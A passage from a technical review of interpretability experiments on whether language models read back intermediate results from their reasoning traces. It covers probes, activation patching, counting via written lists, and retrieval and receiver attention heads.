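Edits to the grid traces succeeded clearly more often, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the shortcuts in multiplication. The comparison may be unfair if it is based only on the final answer. In the grid above, changing the 20 in the first row to 25 raises several neighbouring sums, but the best path doesn't go through them, and the final sum is still 498. A model that ignored this edit would also give the expected answer.

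Like any edit to the text, these favour reading back over recomputing but can't separate the written token from its hidden state.

### What a probe may be reading

Merin argues that researchers can easily misread probes of the kind Kudo and colleagues used, whether they fail or succeed.

To test whether probes can miss information that is present, Merin took school maths questions and made ten copies of each that differed only in the last digit of one number. Any difference between the model's states at the end of these ten prompts must come from that digit. Merin subtracted the ten copies' average state from each copy's state and trained a classifier to identify the digit from what remained. On kinds of question not in its training data, the classifier was correct 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models, and more than 90% in a fourth.

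An ordinary classifier, which takes one prompt at a time, identified the digit with only 12% to 27% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. With 45,000 training questions, the best accuracy was 52%. The digit changes the state slightly, and the much larger differences between questions make that change hard to detect.

The arithmetic problems of Kudo and colleagues vary less, so ordinary probes should work better on them. But in Merin's replication, probes at the end of the prompt could read the first digit of B's equation only 59% of the time, although minimal pairs showed that the digit was fully present. The 90% rule would count this digit as absent even though the prompt states it.

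A successful probe is also ambiguous, because a probe for a sum may be reading copies of the two numbers being added. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about benches in a park and varied either their number or their colour. Classifiers trained on minimal pairs could detect both at the end of the prompt, so the model carries information about earlier tokens even when it doesn't need it.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden state contains copies of the digits d₁ and d₂ but not their sum. A linear classifier gives every candidate answer s a score, to which each digit contributes separately. It could use

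score(s) = 2s·d₁ + 2s·d₂ − s².

This score equals (d₁ + d₂)² − (d₁ + d₂ − s)², so the correct sum always gets the highest score. With 2 and 3, the candidates 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. The addition is therefore done by the classifier rather than the model. Keeping some sums out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because the same rule works for those sums too. Kudo and colleagues' problems mix plus and minus signs, so this exact rule would not always work on them, but a similar one could still do better than guessing.

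Merin therefore compares each probe with a classifier given only the digits. On Kudo and colleagues' problems, the probes scored 12 to 38 percentage points higher than this baseline. So the model combines the digits before it writes the trace, but not necessarily into the result the problem asks for. For example, a probe could decode both 3 + 2 and 3 − 2 from a general mixture of 3 and 2.

To separate the two, Merin changes the sign in the problem. Let D₊ be how much more of the variation in the hidden states the sum explains than the difference does, on addition problems, after the effect of the separate digits has been removed. D₋ is how much more the difference explains on subtraction problems. The test uses their average,

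I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2.

If a model's states simply favour differences, D₋ rises and D₊ falls by the same amount, and I stays the same. To count as a computed result, a value must have positive D₊ and D₋, and I must be at least 30% of the variation that the required result explains. None of the 420 simulated cases that contained mixtures but no computed result met these criteria.

### Readable values that the model does not use

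Even a value that passes this test may play no part in the answer. To test for use, Merin exchanges only the part of the hidden state that encodes the value,

h ← h + UUᵀ(h′ − h),

where h′ is the matching state from another problem and the columns of U span the directions that encode the value. Merin first removes the directions that encode copies of the input digits, so that the exchange can't work through them.

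This intervention changed the next result in 81% of pairs when Merin applied it to the written digit in "b = 5, a = 6". Exchanging random directions never changed the result, while exchanging the whole state changed it in 89% of pairs. In problems where a = 0 + b, so that the model only has to copy the digit, the rate was only 63%.

Merin included this experiment to check the method, and notes that a positive result was almost guaranteed because the state at a written digit encodes that digit. The experiment still helps show whether the model recomputes b, because the prompt still contained the original equation for b and a model that solved it again would have kept its answer.

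Another check used a value the model never writes. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", with 1,038 cities. The model has to identify the country before it can name the capital. The two positions of interest are the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt.

Swapping the part of the hidden state that encodes the country, at the city's name, made the model output the other country's capital in 79% of cases. Swapping random directions, or directions that reflect only the name's spelling, had no effect. The model therefore stores the country in the hidden state at the city's name and uses it from there, although the country is not written in any token.

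From layer 12 onwards, a simple classifier could identify the country from the model's state at the end of the prompt with 92% to 100% accuracy. But replacing that whole state almost never changed the answer in any layer tested up to layer 20. By layer 24, replacing it always changed the answer, because the model had found the capital by then. In the middle layers, the country is about equally readable at both positions, but the answer depends only on the state at the other position.

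Merin found the same separation in five small transformers trained on a task with one unwritten intermediate value. In all five, exchanging the value at the position that held it for later use, eight tokens before the answer, changed the answer. The value was still readable at the filler tokens in between, but exchanging it there had little effect.

### Without a trace, the model goes back to the digits

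If a model has to answer at once, it could compute b as it reads the equation for b and store the result for later. Merin tested this on problems that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without a trace. Consider these two:

- a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1, so b is 4 and a is 6
- a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, so b is 5 and a is 6

Suppose the model is solving the problem with b = 4, and an experimenter replaces its stored b with the one from the other problem. The model should then answer 2 + 5 = 7, which is not the answer to either problem.

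Five tokens lie between b's equation and the position just before the answer: a semicolon, the letter and question mark of the question, and "a" and "=" from the line that the model completes. Merin replaced the whole state at all five, in every layer, but the answer changed as expected if they stored b in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the state at the digit that differs, here the 1 in 3 + 1, changed the answer that way in 88% to 90% of pairs. Later tokens don't seem to hold b on its own.

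This test can't detect whether the model has stored the finished answer, because both problems have the same answer. Merin therefore repeated it with pairs of problems that have the same first number but different answers, such as a = 2 + b with b = 3 + 1 or b = 3 + 2. In this version, the model would give the other problem's answer whether it had stored b or the finished answer.

| State replaced | Same answer | Different answers |
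|---|---|---|
| All five tokens after b's equation | 0.2–0.3% | 8.1–8.3% |
| The digit that differs | 88–90% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Only the "=" | – | 5.4–5.8% |
| The other four tokens | – | 1.1–2.0% |

The 8% is below the 10% threshold Merin had set in advance for a stored value. Most of it comes from the equals sign right before the answer. That position may contain a weak version of the answer or some combination of the inputs, and the test can't distinguish the two.

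The digits in the prompt remain important until late in the network. Replacing the state at the digit that differs still changed the answer in 40% to 70% of the pairs with equal answers after layer 22 of 28, but in 2% or less after layer 23. The model appears to gather the digits late and produce the answer in its last layers, without first storing b at a later token. Merin points out that a memorised table of answers for each combination of digits would give the same result.

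This is the direct path in its simplest form. When the same model writes "b = 5" first in this task, the next result instead depends mostly on the state at the written digit, even though the digits of the original equation are still in the prompt.

### An early result remains possible

The findings without a trace support Kudo and colleagues about b, because the model doesn't pass on b by itself while reading the prompt. But a model that is about to write a trace may process the same prompt differently, and Merin's protocol can't show whether it computes b early in that case.

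Merin first reproduced the original probe results at a somewhat higher level, with 64% for b and 32% for a before the trace. The sign test was inconclusive. At both prompt positions Merin examined, the states favoured the difference over the sum, even on addition problems. But Merin found the same pattern three tokens before the model writes b in the short trace, when the value is about to be needed, so the pattern in the prompt doesn't show that the model has no result yet.

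In the short trace, exchanging part of the state at the end of b's equation changed the written b in 30% of pairs when that part included the directions for the copied digit. Without those directions, the rate fell to 2%, barely more than for random directions. Most of what looks like an early result there is therefore a copy of a digit from the prompt. At the last token of the prompt, even replacing the whole state had no effect on the written b, so smaller exchanges could not show whether the model uses anything stored there.

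Merin tested only one of the nine models on one of the five levels, and these tests would have missed a result stored elsewhere or in a different form. On easier questions, a model may also settle on its answer before it writes anything. If the model does represent the 5 in these problems before writing it, that could help it write "b = 5", but the next step mostly depends on the state at the written digit.

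## Counting through a written list

A model can count by listing each item it finds without writing the running total, whereas a model that writes "B = 5" puts the value itself into the text. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models keep count in such lists. They also erased the prompt and the trace separately to find out which one the final count depends on.

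### Records hidden in a long passage

Shan and colleagues inserted records such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" into long passages from Paul Graham's essays, then asked the model to count the records. The model gave the total immediately in non-thinking mode, but in thinking mode it first wrote a trace that usually listed the records one by one.

They compared the two modes in 12 models or pairs of models, using passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens that contained 1 to 20 records. In the shortest passages, median accuracy without a reasoning trace fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Thinking raised average accuracy across all counts and lengths by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

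Thinking still did worse when many records were scattered through a long passage. If each lookup fails independently with probability γ, the chance of a complete list of N records is

(1 − γ)ᴺ.

If 2% of lookups fail, the model would get 82% of ten-record lists right and 67% of twenty-record lists. A version of this formula fits the median accuracies well, but Shan and colleagues estimated γ from the final answers rather than by counting failed lookups.

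They looked inside two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using passages of about 10,000 tokens with up to ten records.

### Broad and targeted retrieval

A model that answers at once has to gather everything at a single position, the last token of "Total:". Let mⱼ be the attention that a head at this position gives to record j, added up over the record's tokens. If M is the sum of all mⱼ, then pⱼ = mⱼ / M is the share of record j. The broad retrieval score is

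B = M · exp(H) / N, where H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

H is the entropy of the shares, and exp(H) is the effective number of records the head attends to. This number equals N if the head attends equally to all N records and 1 if it attends to only one. A head therefore scores high only if it attends strongly to the records and spreads that attention over many of them.

In thinking mode, the targeted retrieval score T is the average attention a head gives to the record that the model is about to list, measured just before each list item.

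Suppose a passage has four records and a head gives them 0.6 of its attention in total. Applying both scores to the same weights shows how they differ:

| How the head divides the 0.6 | exp(H) | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to each record | 4 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 to the next record and 0.30 to another | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 to the next record | 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

In non-thinking mode, the heads with the highest broad scores covered about 80% of the records by this measure. Zeroing 32 of these heads at the answer position changed Qwen's count by 54.5% of the true number on average, and zeroing six changed Gemma's by 24.7%. Zeroing random heads from the same layers changed Qwen's count by 4.0% and Gemma's by 6.0%. In thinking mode, some heads shifted their attention from record to record as the list grew. In one list of ten records, around 90% of the attention a Qwen head gave to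 records went to the next record at each of three successive steps.

The direct route works badly for large counts, possibly in part because the information it gathers is imprecise. Shan and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the ends of all first records, all second records and so on, then matched each new state to the nearest average. This identified a record's place in the sequence only 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma. Shifting the states at the last record towards a higher or lower count didn't reliably change the answer.

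Other work on counting without a list has found more usable counters. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, report that the model updates an internal count with each item, stores it mainly at the last item, and still uses it when it is transplanted into another context. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that shifting the count at every item position changed the answer in three of six models. These counters seem to vary between models and tasks.

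### Finding the next record

To test the heads that find the next record, Shan and colleagues zeroed the outputs of 128 of Qwen's 1,152 heads and six of the 56 Gemma heads that can attend to the whole context. They turned the heads off just before the model listed the final record and kept them off for the rest of the output. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the failure rates.

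| | Qwen, selected heads | Qwen, random heads | Gemma, selected heads | Gemma, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong next record | 60 | 10 | 80 | 6.7 |
| Wrong final count | 100 | 36.7 | 100 | 56.7 |

The selected heads clearly matter for the next record, because removing the same number of random heads from the same layers had little effect on it. The final count is weaker evidence, because removing random heads made Qwen get more than a third of its totals wrong and Gemma more than half. Part of the damage therefore comes from running a model with missing heads for many tokens. Removing the selected heads instead raised the failure rate by a further 63.3 points for Qwen and 43.3 for Gemma. These differences may understate how much the selected heads matter, since a failure rate can't go above 100%.

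A wrong total doesn't imply a failed lookup. The model usually still found the last record after the random heads were removed, but then went wrong while finishing the trace or writing the total. When Shan and colleagues removed only 64 of Qwen's selected heads, Qwen likewise listed the last record correctly in at least nine of ten cases but got every total wrong. Removing 64 random heads left 86.7% of totals correct, so the selected heads must also contribute something after the last lookup.

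These figures come from only ten lists per model, but two further tasks have larger samples. In the first, the model had to name the record at a given place in the sequence. In the second, it had to count only the cities or only the flowers in a mixed set of records. With 128 selected heads removed, Qwen listed the correct next record 10.9% of the time in the first task and 16.5% in the second, compared with 98.1% and 91.3% when random heads were removed. With eight selected heads removed, Gemma did so 44.7% and 17.6% of the time, compared with 87.9% and 53.6% for random heads.

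### Making the list skip a record

To list the right record next, the model has to know how far it has got. In a numbered list, it can read this from the last number. Shan and colleagues therefore used lists without item numbers. Qwen sometimes writes such lists without being asked. The researchers told Gemma to begin every line with "FOUND:" and not to mention how many records it had found.

The experimenters use the term "counter states" for the hidden states that track progress through the list. Suppose the model has listed five records. In one middle layer, the experimenters replace the hidden states across the fifth record with those from the sixth. The text still ends with the fifth record, so a model following the text should list the sixth next. If it relies on the transplanted states instead, it should skip to the seventh.

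Qwen skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers put an item's own states back instead, Qwen skipped ahead in no trials and Gemma in two. After a skip, the list continued in order without another patch in all 24 Qwen cases and in 20 of the 21 Gemma cases.

Transplants also worked in the other direction. When given states from an earlier item, Qwen repeated the record it had just listed in 29 of 30 trials, and Gemma did so in 22. Gemma then usually continued in order, but Qwen did so in only five of its 29 cases. Shan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that Qwen may treat a repeated record as the start of a recheck.

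The name "counter state" may be too strong, because the states from the sixth item contain that record's city and score as well as its place in the list. A head could use the city to find the next record in the passage without using a number. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their patches transfer content and progress together. Patching in states from the sixth item of a passage with different cities would help separate the two.

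Classifiers provide some evidence that the states also represent a number. In the unnumbered lists, assigning each item's state to the nearest average identified its place 70% of the time in Qwen and 48% in Gemma, compared with 10% by chance. But the classifiers may have relied on the item's position in the text, which is correlated with its place in the list. Shan and colleagues also report 98% for Qwen, but only for correct lists in which every item had a written number.

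### Reading the finished list

To study the final count, Shan and colleagues kept each generated trace fixed, zeroed either the records in the prompt or the whole trace, and let the model write the total. They zeroed the embeddings and every layer's output at those positions. They did this with traces from thinking mode and with bulleted lists that the models wrote with thinking switched off. The bullets contained cities and scores but no item numbers.

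| Correct totals | Qwen, thinking | Gemma, thinking | Qwen, bullets | Gemma, bullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing erased | 97% | 70% | 100% | 79% |
| Records in the prompt erased | 97% | 70% | 91% | 62% |
| Trace erased | 1% | 15% | 12% | 30% |

Once the thinking trace is complete, the models no longer need the records. The trace can undermine a knockout of the prompt by relaying information from it, but this is less of a worry here because the zeros begin at the embeddings. The model presumably processes the trace without access to the records too, so the trace can pass on only the information from them that is in its text.

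The 1% score after erasing the trace is harder to interpret. When Qwen answered immediately, it was right on 87 of 100 passages with one to five records. If it could still answer that way after the trace was erased, it should have scored far above 1%, even though the passages in this test had up to ten records. Perhaps the model doesn't look for the records again after writing a trace, but the zeros may also have disrupted the answer. Erasing an equal amount of unrelated text would have helped distinguish between these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include this.

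The model could get the total from a numbered list by copying the last number. The bulleted lists have no numbers to copy, yet the total still depends mostly on the list. The trace positions therefore hold the information needed for the count, even though the count is not written there. The prompt also contributes, since erasing the records lowered Qwen's score by 9 points and Gemma's by 17.

A model could get a total from unnumbered bullets in two ways. The state at the last bullet may already represent its place in the list, so the answer position only has to read it. Or the answer position may attend to all the bullets and count them there, much as it does with the records in non-thinking mode. Transplanting states between bullets again made the lists skip ahead, in 25 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma. This result favours the first explanation, but the experiment tests which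 record comes next, not how the model arrives at the total.

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a task where the model receives letters one at a time and then says which of two was more frequent. Without a reasoning trace, the last few letters influenced the answer most. With a trace, all letters had nearly equal influence. Yet when the model answered, its attention to the original letters still went mainly to the first and last ones, so the middle letters probably influenced the answer by another route.

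The traces that Xue and colleagues inspected suggest that route ran through the written counts. The models went through the letters in order and wrote down counts, and the answer position then attended partly to those counts. The researchers didn't intervene on the traces, but they propose changing the written counts or disrupting attention to them as the next step.

### Small models that learn to list

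Shan and colleagues also trained two small transformers from scratch to see whether ordinary next-token training produces both kinds of retrieval. Each had four layers and about 13 million parameters. The input was a shuffled string of 256 characters from Shakespeare, and the task was to count how often any of three given characters appeared. One model learned to write each matching character in order, without numbers, and then the count, while the other learned to write only the count.

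The model with a list got 95% of the counts right, compared with 21% for the model without one. Heads with high targeted scores emerged in the last layer of the model with a list, and heads with high broad scores emerged in the first layer of the model without one. Shan and colleagues trained each model only once, so these heads might emerge elsewhere in other runs.

Erasing parts of the context separated the two tasks of the model with a list:

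| What the model has to produce | Nothing erased | Matching characters in the prompt erased | List erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next character in the list | 96% | 21% | 79% |
| Final count | 95% | 95% | 59% |

The model thus depends mainly on the prompt to extend the list and on the list to give the total. Erasing only the latest item harmed its prediction of the next character as much as erasing the entire list so far. The information needed from the list for this lookup therefore seems to be stored at the latest item, as in the transplants between items in the larger models.

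Surprisingly, the model still gets 59% of the totals right without the list. This may be because erasing the hidden states leaves the token positions unchanged. Each item is exactly two tokens, so the model could work out the length of the list from the distance between the input and the answer.

The model also seems to have learned the lookup later than the final readout. After 400 of 10,000 training steps, it wrote a fully correct list in only 2% of cases, but when the researchers supplied a correct list, a classifier could always identify the right total at the answer position. Here too, the classifier may have been detecting the length of the list.

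### Adding up written subtotals

A model can also count a list in larger parts and write each subtotal as a number. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models lists such as "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple", with bars between the parts. The models had to write the count for each part and then add the counts.

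On lists of 11 to 20 items, Qwen2.5-7B got 95% right when the list was divided by bars and the model wrote subtotals. Without bars, it got 38% right when it answered at once and 45% when it reasoned step by step. With bars but no chance to write subtotals, it got 20%. Most models needed both the bars and the written subtotals, but on lists of more than 20 items, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better without writing subtotals.

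Splitting the list into parts keeps each count small enough for the model to do without listing the items. In Qwen2.5-7B, the count restarts after every bar, and the state at the last item and comma of each part holds the result. The model attends to these positions when it writes the subtotal. When it writes the final sum, it attends strongly to the subtotals and only weakly to the original items. Errors arose mostly in the subtotals, which the models then added correctly in 86% to 100% of cases.

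Hasani and colleagues tested whether the sum depends on what the model stores at the subtotals by swapping hidden states between two traces. In their example, one trace has the subtotals 7, 4 and 8 (sum 19) and the other has 5, 6 and 3 (sum 14). They swapped the states at the second subtotal and at the colon and space before it, in layers 18 to 24. The sums changed to 21 and 12, as if the first trace contained a 6 and the second a 4, although the written digits stayed the same. Across many such pairs, the probabilities shifted on average towards the new sums, but Hasani and colleagues don't report how often the model wrote them.

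Attention knockouts in Qwen2.5-7B showed that writing a subtotal and reading it back depend on different heads. Blocking head 13 in layer 22 did the most harm to the subtotals, and blocking head 1 in the same layer did the most harm to the final sum.

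## Heads that look back in pretrained and reasoning models

When a model lists records or adds up subtotals, researchers know what a head should fetch at each step. They are less sure in ordinary reasoning, because a head that attends to an earlier sentence may be fetching a number, a plan or only the general topic. Researchers have selected such heads in several ways, and the method they use largely determines whether they can learn anything about intermediate results from an experiment.

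### Logic puzzles in Llama-2 7B

Some of the earliest work, from 2024, used puzzles about made-up creatures, which a model can't solve from memory. In one puzzle that Dutta and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus. The model has to say whether Max is bright. It writes five short sentences, and the researchers examined how it predicts the first and last word of each.

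To score the heads, they replaced the outputs of all heads at one position with averages from other puzzles, restored one head's original output and measured how far the prediction recovered. They used averages because zeros disrupted the model too much. Using these scores, they replaced the outputs of 475 to 663 of the 1,024 heads with averages, depending on the word, and the model kept at least 88% of its correct predictions. The task needs only about half of the heads, but this doesn't show what information those heads retrieve.

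The lower half of the network seems to link related names. Dutta and colleagues trained a classifier that could distinguish, from pairs of hidden states, whether two names were connected, explicitly not connected or unrelated in the puzzle. Its accuracy peaked between layers 10 and 15 of 32. A linear classifier failed at the same task. They conclude that heads move information from one name to the other, for instance from "lempus" to "tumpus". But connected names also appear in the same sentence, so the successful classifier may have partly detected how close together they were.

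The heads that write the next word into the residual stream appear only from about layer 16. The researchers followed attention backwards from these heads to find the source of the word. The table shows when at least one of the parallel routes led to the model's own reasoning trace.

| Sentence the model writes | First word taken from the trace? | Last word taken from the trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Max is a lempus | no | no |
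| Lempuses are tumpuses | no | no |
| Max is a tumpus | by a few heads | yes |
| Tumpuses are bright | no | no |
| Max is bright | by a few heads | yes |

The third and fifth sentences of the trace are new conclusions, while the others repeat premises from the question. To complete "Max is a tumpus", some heads take "tumpus" from the trace, but the model had copied it there from the question one sentence earlier. The fourth sentence builds on the new conclusion, but the heads take its first word from the question. The trace seems to serve mostly as a second copy of the premises here. The researchers didn't switch off any of these routes while tracing them, so we know only that the routes were available, not that the model needed them.

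### Retrieval heads and the question

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, selected heads by how often they copy. They hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head gets credit for a token if, at the moment the model writes it, the head attends most strongly to the same token in the hidden sentence. The retrieval score is

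tokens the head copied / tokens in the hidden sentence,

so a head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. In about 600 tests per model, only 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. Masking the 50 strongest heads pushed every model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50, while masking random heads did much less harm.

Wu and colleagues then masked these retrieval heads in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as it answered exam questions, school maths problems, and questions that combine several facts. Masking either retrieval heads or random heads made little difference when the model answered directly, but masking the retrieval heads clearly lowered its accuracy when it reasoned step by step.

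They say this happens because each step has to refer back to earlier information. That could include results in the trace, but in the errors they describe, the model overlooked facts in the question and made up others, so its reasoning started from false premises. Masking a head stops it from reading the question as well as the trace, and the selection test favors heads that copy from the prompt. A trace also has many more tokens than a short answer, so masking has more chances to cause an error. Blocking the same heads from the question alone, and then from the trace alone, would show which of the two the steps depend on.

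A follow-up has the same ambiguity. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, run a model with and without its retrieval heads and favour the tokens that become less likely without them. If p is a token's probability in the full model and q its probability in the masked one, the new score is

(1 + α) log p − α log q,

where α grows with the full model's uncertainty. They report that this improves step-by-step answers to questions that combine several facts. The improvement could come from better reading of the question, the supporting documents or the trace.

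### A different set of heads for each token

Wu and colleagues masked a fixed set of heads throughout the answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the heads doing the copying change from one token to the next. They used a similar test, with a random string of characters as the hidden information. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads copied the right token at any one step, but 238 did so at least once. On average, 28% of the heads active at either of two successive steps were active at both. In four other models, the average was between 32% and 51%.

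To see whether these heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran the model twice for every token. The first run showed which heads were copying. When they masked those heads in the second run, Llama 3.1 8B failed almost every test. Masking the same average number of heads from a fixed list, or at random, did much less harm. When they masked only some of the active heads, heads from the fixed list partly took over, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20.

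A large effect is unsurprising, because the procedure selects heads at the moment they are copying the right token. But the result shows that a fixed list misses many heads that matter at particular steps. Experiments that mask the heads on such a list, including those on chains of thought, may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on retrieval.

Lin and colleagues also tested questions that require combining facts from several passages. Since the model doesn't simply copy the answer, they scored heads by the share of their attention that went to the relevant facts. Masking the heads active at each step again did the most harm. These heads' attention also helped find useful passages. Llama 3.1 8B got 45.6% of answers exactly right when it could see only the text around the tokens that five predicted heads attended to, compared with 39.8% for five fixed heads and 27.2% for random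 ones. One smaller model did better with the fixed heads.

All the relevant facts were in the prompt, however, and the score leaves out a window of recent tokens, where a freshly written result would be. These experiments show that models switch between attention heads as they look up source material. They may read back their own results the same way, but the experiments don't test this.

The hidden state at one token also predicts which heads will be active soon after. The strongest correlation was 0.97 for the same step, 0.93 for the next and 0.92 for the one after. Lin and colleagues interpret this as planning, but the correlation could also be high because successive steps in copying the same string are similar.

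### From the finished reasoning to the answer

Reasoning models usually write their answer separately after the trace, so researchers can ask which heads carry information from the trace to the answer. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. They averaged each head's attention from the answer to the reasoning over 100 maths problems and took the ten highest-scoring heads in each model, which they call reasoning-focus heads. Most of these are in the middle layers, and few are among the ten strongest retrieval heads.

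High average attention to the reasoning can be an artefact of the reasoning's length. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives most of it to the reasoning only because that is the longest part of the text. The researchers found some heads like this in early layers and treated them separately.

As the model writes the answer, the attention of the middle-layer heads instead moves forward through the reasoning, much as the heads in the counting experiments moved from record to record. It often stops near a word such as "wait", where the model has finished a solution and begins to check it. Sometimes it follows two or more solutions in parallel. The heads appear to track the solution that the model is writing up, and could be fetching its wording, formulas and order of steps as well as intermediate results.

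Such a head can help to trace an error, as in one problem where the model had to simplify an expression to 6r² − 4r − 24 but left out the −24. In its reasoning, the model claimed without explanation that the constant term, C, was zero. Just before this claim, a reasoning-focus head attended strongly to an earlier remark that the r³ term was zero and could be ignored. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model confused the two terms. If so, it misread an intermediate result, but the only evidence is the attention pattern in one trace. The researchers didn't block the attention to see whether the claim disappeared.

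They did use activation patching on simpler questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides. A matching question asked about a hexagon. They aligned the two traces and patched the hidden state at the digit near the end of the reasoning from one run into the other. Let D be the difference between the scores of the two possible answers. The effect of the patch is

(D after patching − D before) / (D in the source run − D before).

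A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the model favours the new answer as strongly as in the source run. In this example, patches at the digit reached about 0.5. If the two runs favour their answers equally strongly, the patched model gives 5 and 6 about the same probability.

Patches at the digit stopped working in the middle layers, where patches at the last tokens before the final answer began to work. Attention therefore seems to carry the digit to the answer in these layers, which are roughly the ones that contain the reasoning-focus heads. Zhang and colleagues didn't remove the heads, so other heads in the same layers could be responsible. The patches worked better when the digit followed the same formatting command in the reasoning as in the answer, which suggests that a head may attend to the digit by matching the text before it.

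These experiments are good evidence that the answer depends on the state at a written digit. But that digit is the conclusion of the reasoning, which the model only has to repeat, whereas an intermediate value such as the 5 in "B = 5" has to enter another calculation.

### Receiver heads and the structure of a trace

A model may also use particular heads to keep track of a long trace while writing it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family and 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, on ten hard maths problems.

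For each head, they first averaged the attention between tokens to get the attention between sentences. Each sentence then received a score xᵢ, its average attention from later sentences, not counting those close by. To measure how unevenly a head distributes its attention, they used the kurtosis of these scores,

(1/n) Σ ((xᵢ − x̄) / s)⁴,

where n is the number of sentences, x̄ is the average score and s is the standard deviation. The fourth power gives outliers a large influence. Suppose a trace has 100 sentences, and a head gives some of them a higher score than the rest, with equal scores within each group. If only one sentence stands out, the kurtosis is 98. With ten it is about 8, and with fifty it is 1. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads.

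The same heads tended to score highly on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two halves of the data. They attended most to sentences in which the model plans, expresses doubt or checks its work, and very little to sentences with calculations.

The model may still attend to its calculations, because the measure is bad at detecting lookups of single values. If one later sentence attends strongly to a result and a hundred others don't, the result gets a low average. The measure also excludes sentences that use a result soon after the model writes it, and averaging over tokens dilutes the attention to one number in a long sentence. Receiver heads are therefore heads that attend repeatedly to the same sentences, which one would expect for a plan but not for most intermediate results.

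Two experiments that didn't examine the model's internals support this distinction. In the first, Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the trace after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Calculations changed its answers more than any other kind of sentence. In the second, they had the model replace a sentence with one that meant something different and then continue to the end. Replacing plans and expressions of doubt had the largest effect. Replacing a calculation probably matters less because the existing plan leads the model to the same calculation again, which restores the result. The answer may therefore depend on a calculated value even if replacing the sentence that contains it has little effect.

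Bogdan and colleagues tested the receiver heads by removing up to 512 of the model's 1,920 heads and having it attempt 32 problems 16 times each. For comparison, they removed the same number of other heads from the same layers, since receiver heads are more common in late layers.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
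| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy by almost ten points more than removing 512 random heads. This gap was statistically significant, but removing the random heads alone lowered accuracy by 27 points. The gap may be an underestimate, because receiver heads made up most of some late layers and the random set there had to include a few of them. Receiver heads seem somewhat more important than others, but we can't tell from the drop in accuracy what information the model lost.

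### Blocking one sentence at a time

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all later attention to a single sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed in each later sentence. With this block, no later token can read the sentence and pass its content on, as can happen in other knockouts. However, the later text stays the same, so the model can still read any numbers from the blocked sentence that are repeated there.

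The results of blocking attention agreed only loosely with those from replacing sentences. The average correlation was 0.20 across all pairs of sentences and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. The two methods measure different things, since replacing a sentence also changes what the model writes afterwards. Bogdan and colleagues also note that blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

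In one of their traces, the model writes down a value and returns to it much later. The problem is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first gives 20, then converts the number to decimal and gets 419,430 in sentence 32. From this it calculates the correct answer, 19, and notes that the two answers disagree. It therefore turns to checking the conversion in sentence 46 and confirms the value in sentence 59. Blocking sentence 32 markedly affected both sentences 46 and 59.

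This is the study's most direct evidence that later reasoning depends on an earlier result. But the measure picks up any change in the predictions, so the model may have lost the number itself or only the information that it had completed a conversion. A better test of whether the model reads the number would be to change 419,430 and all its later copies in the trace, then check which value the model confirms.

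### Moving head outputs into a direct answer

In their August 2026 patching experiments, Dura and colleagues chose the heads by testing every head of a small Qwen model on 32 simple word problems. For every token in a trace, they took each head's output and inserted it at the position where the model starts its direct answer. They grouped the tokens by part of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, and for each group kept the three heads whose outputs brought the prediction closest to the one the model makes after step-by-step reasoning.

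No single head had a meaningful effect, so they patched the selected heads at the same time. They also repeated the selection with activations from a different problem and with random activations.

However, this type of patch doesn't test whether the answer position reads the trace. A head's output at a token in the trace contains what the head fetched while the model was writing it. The experimenters move this output to the answer position, so attention at that position doesn't have to retrieve it from the trace. A successful patch shows that the output contains something useful for the answer, which could be a number from the problem, an intermediate result or a signal to write a number.

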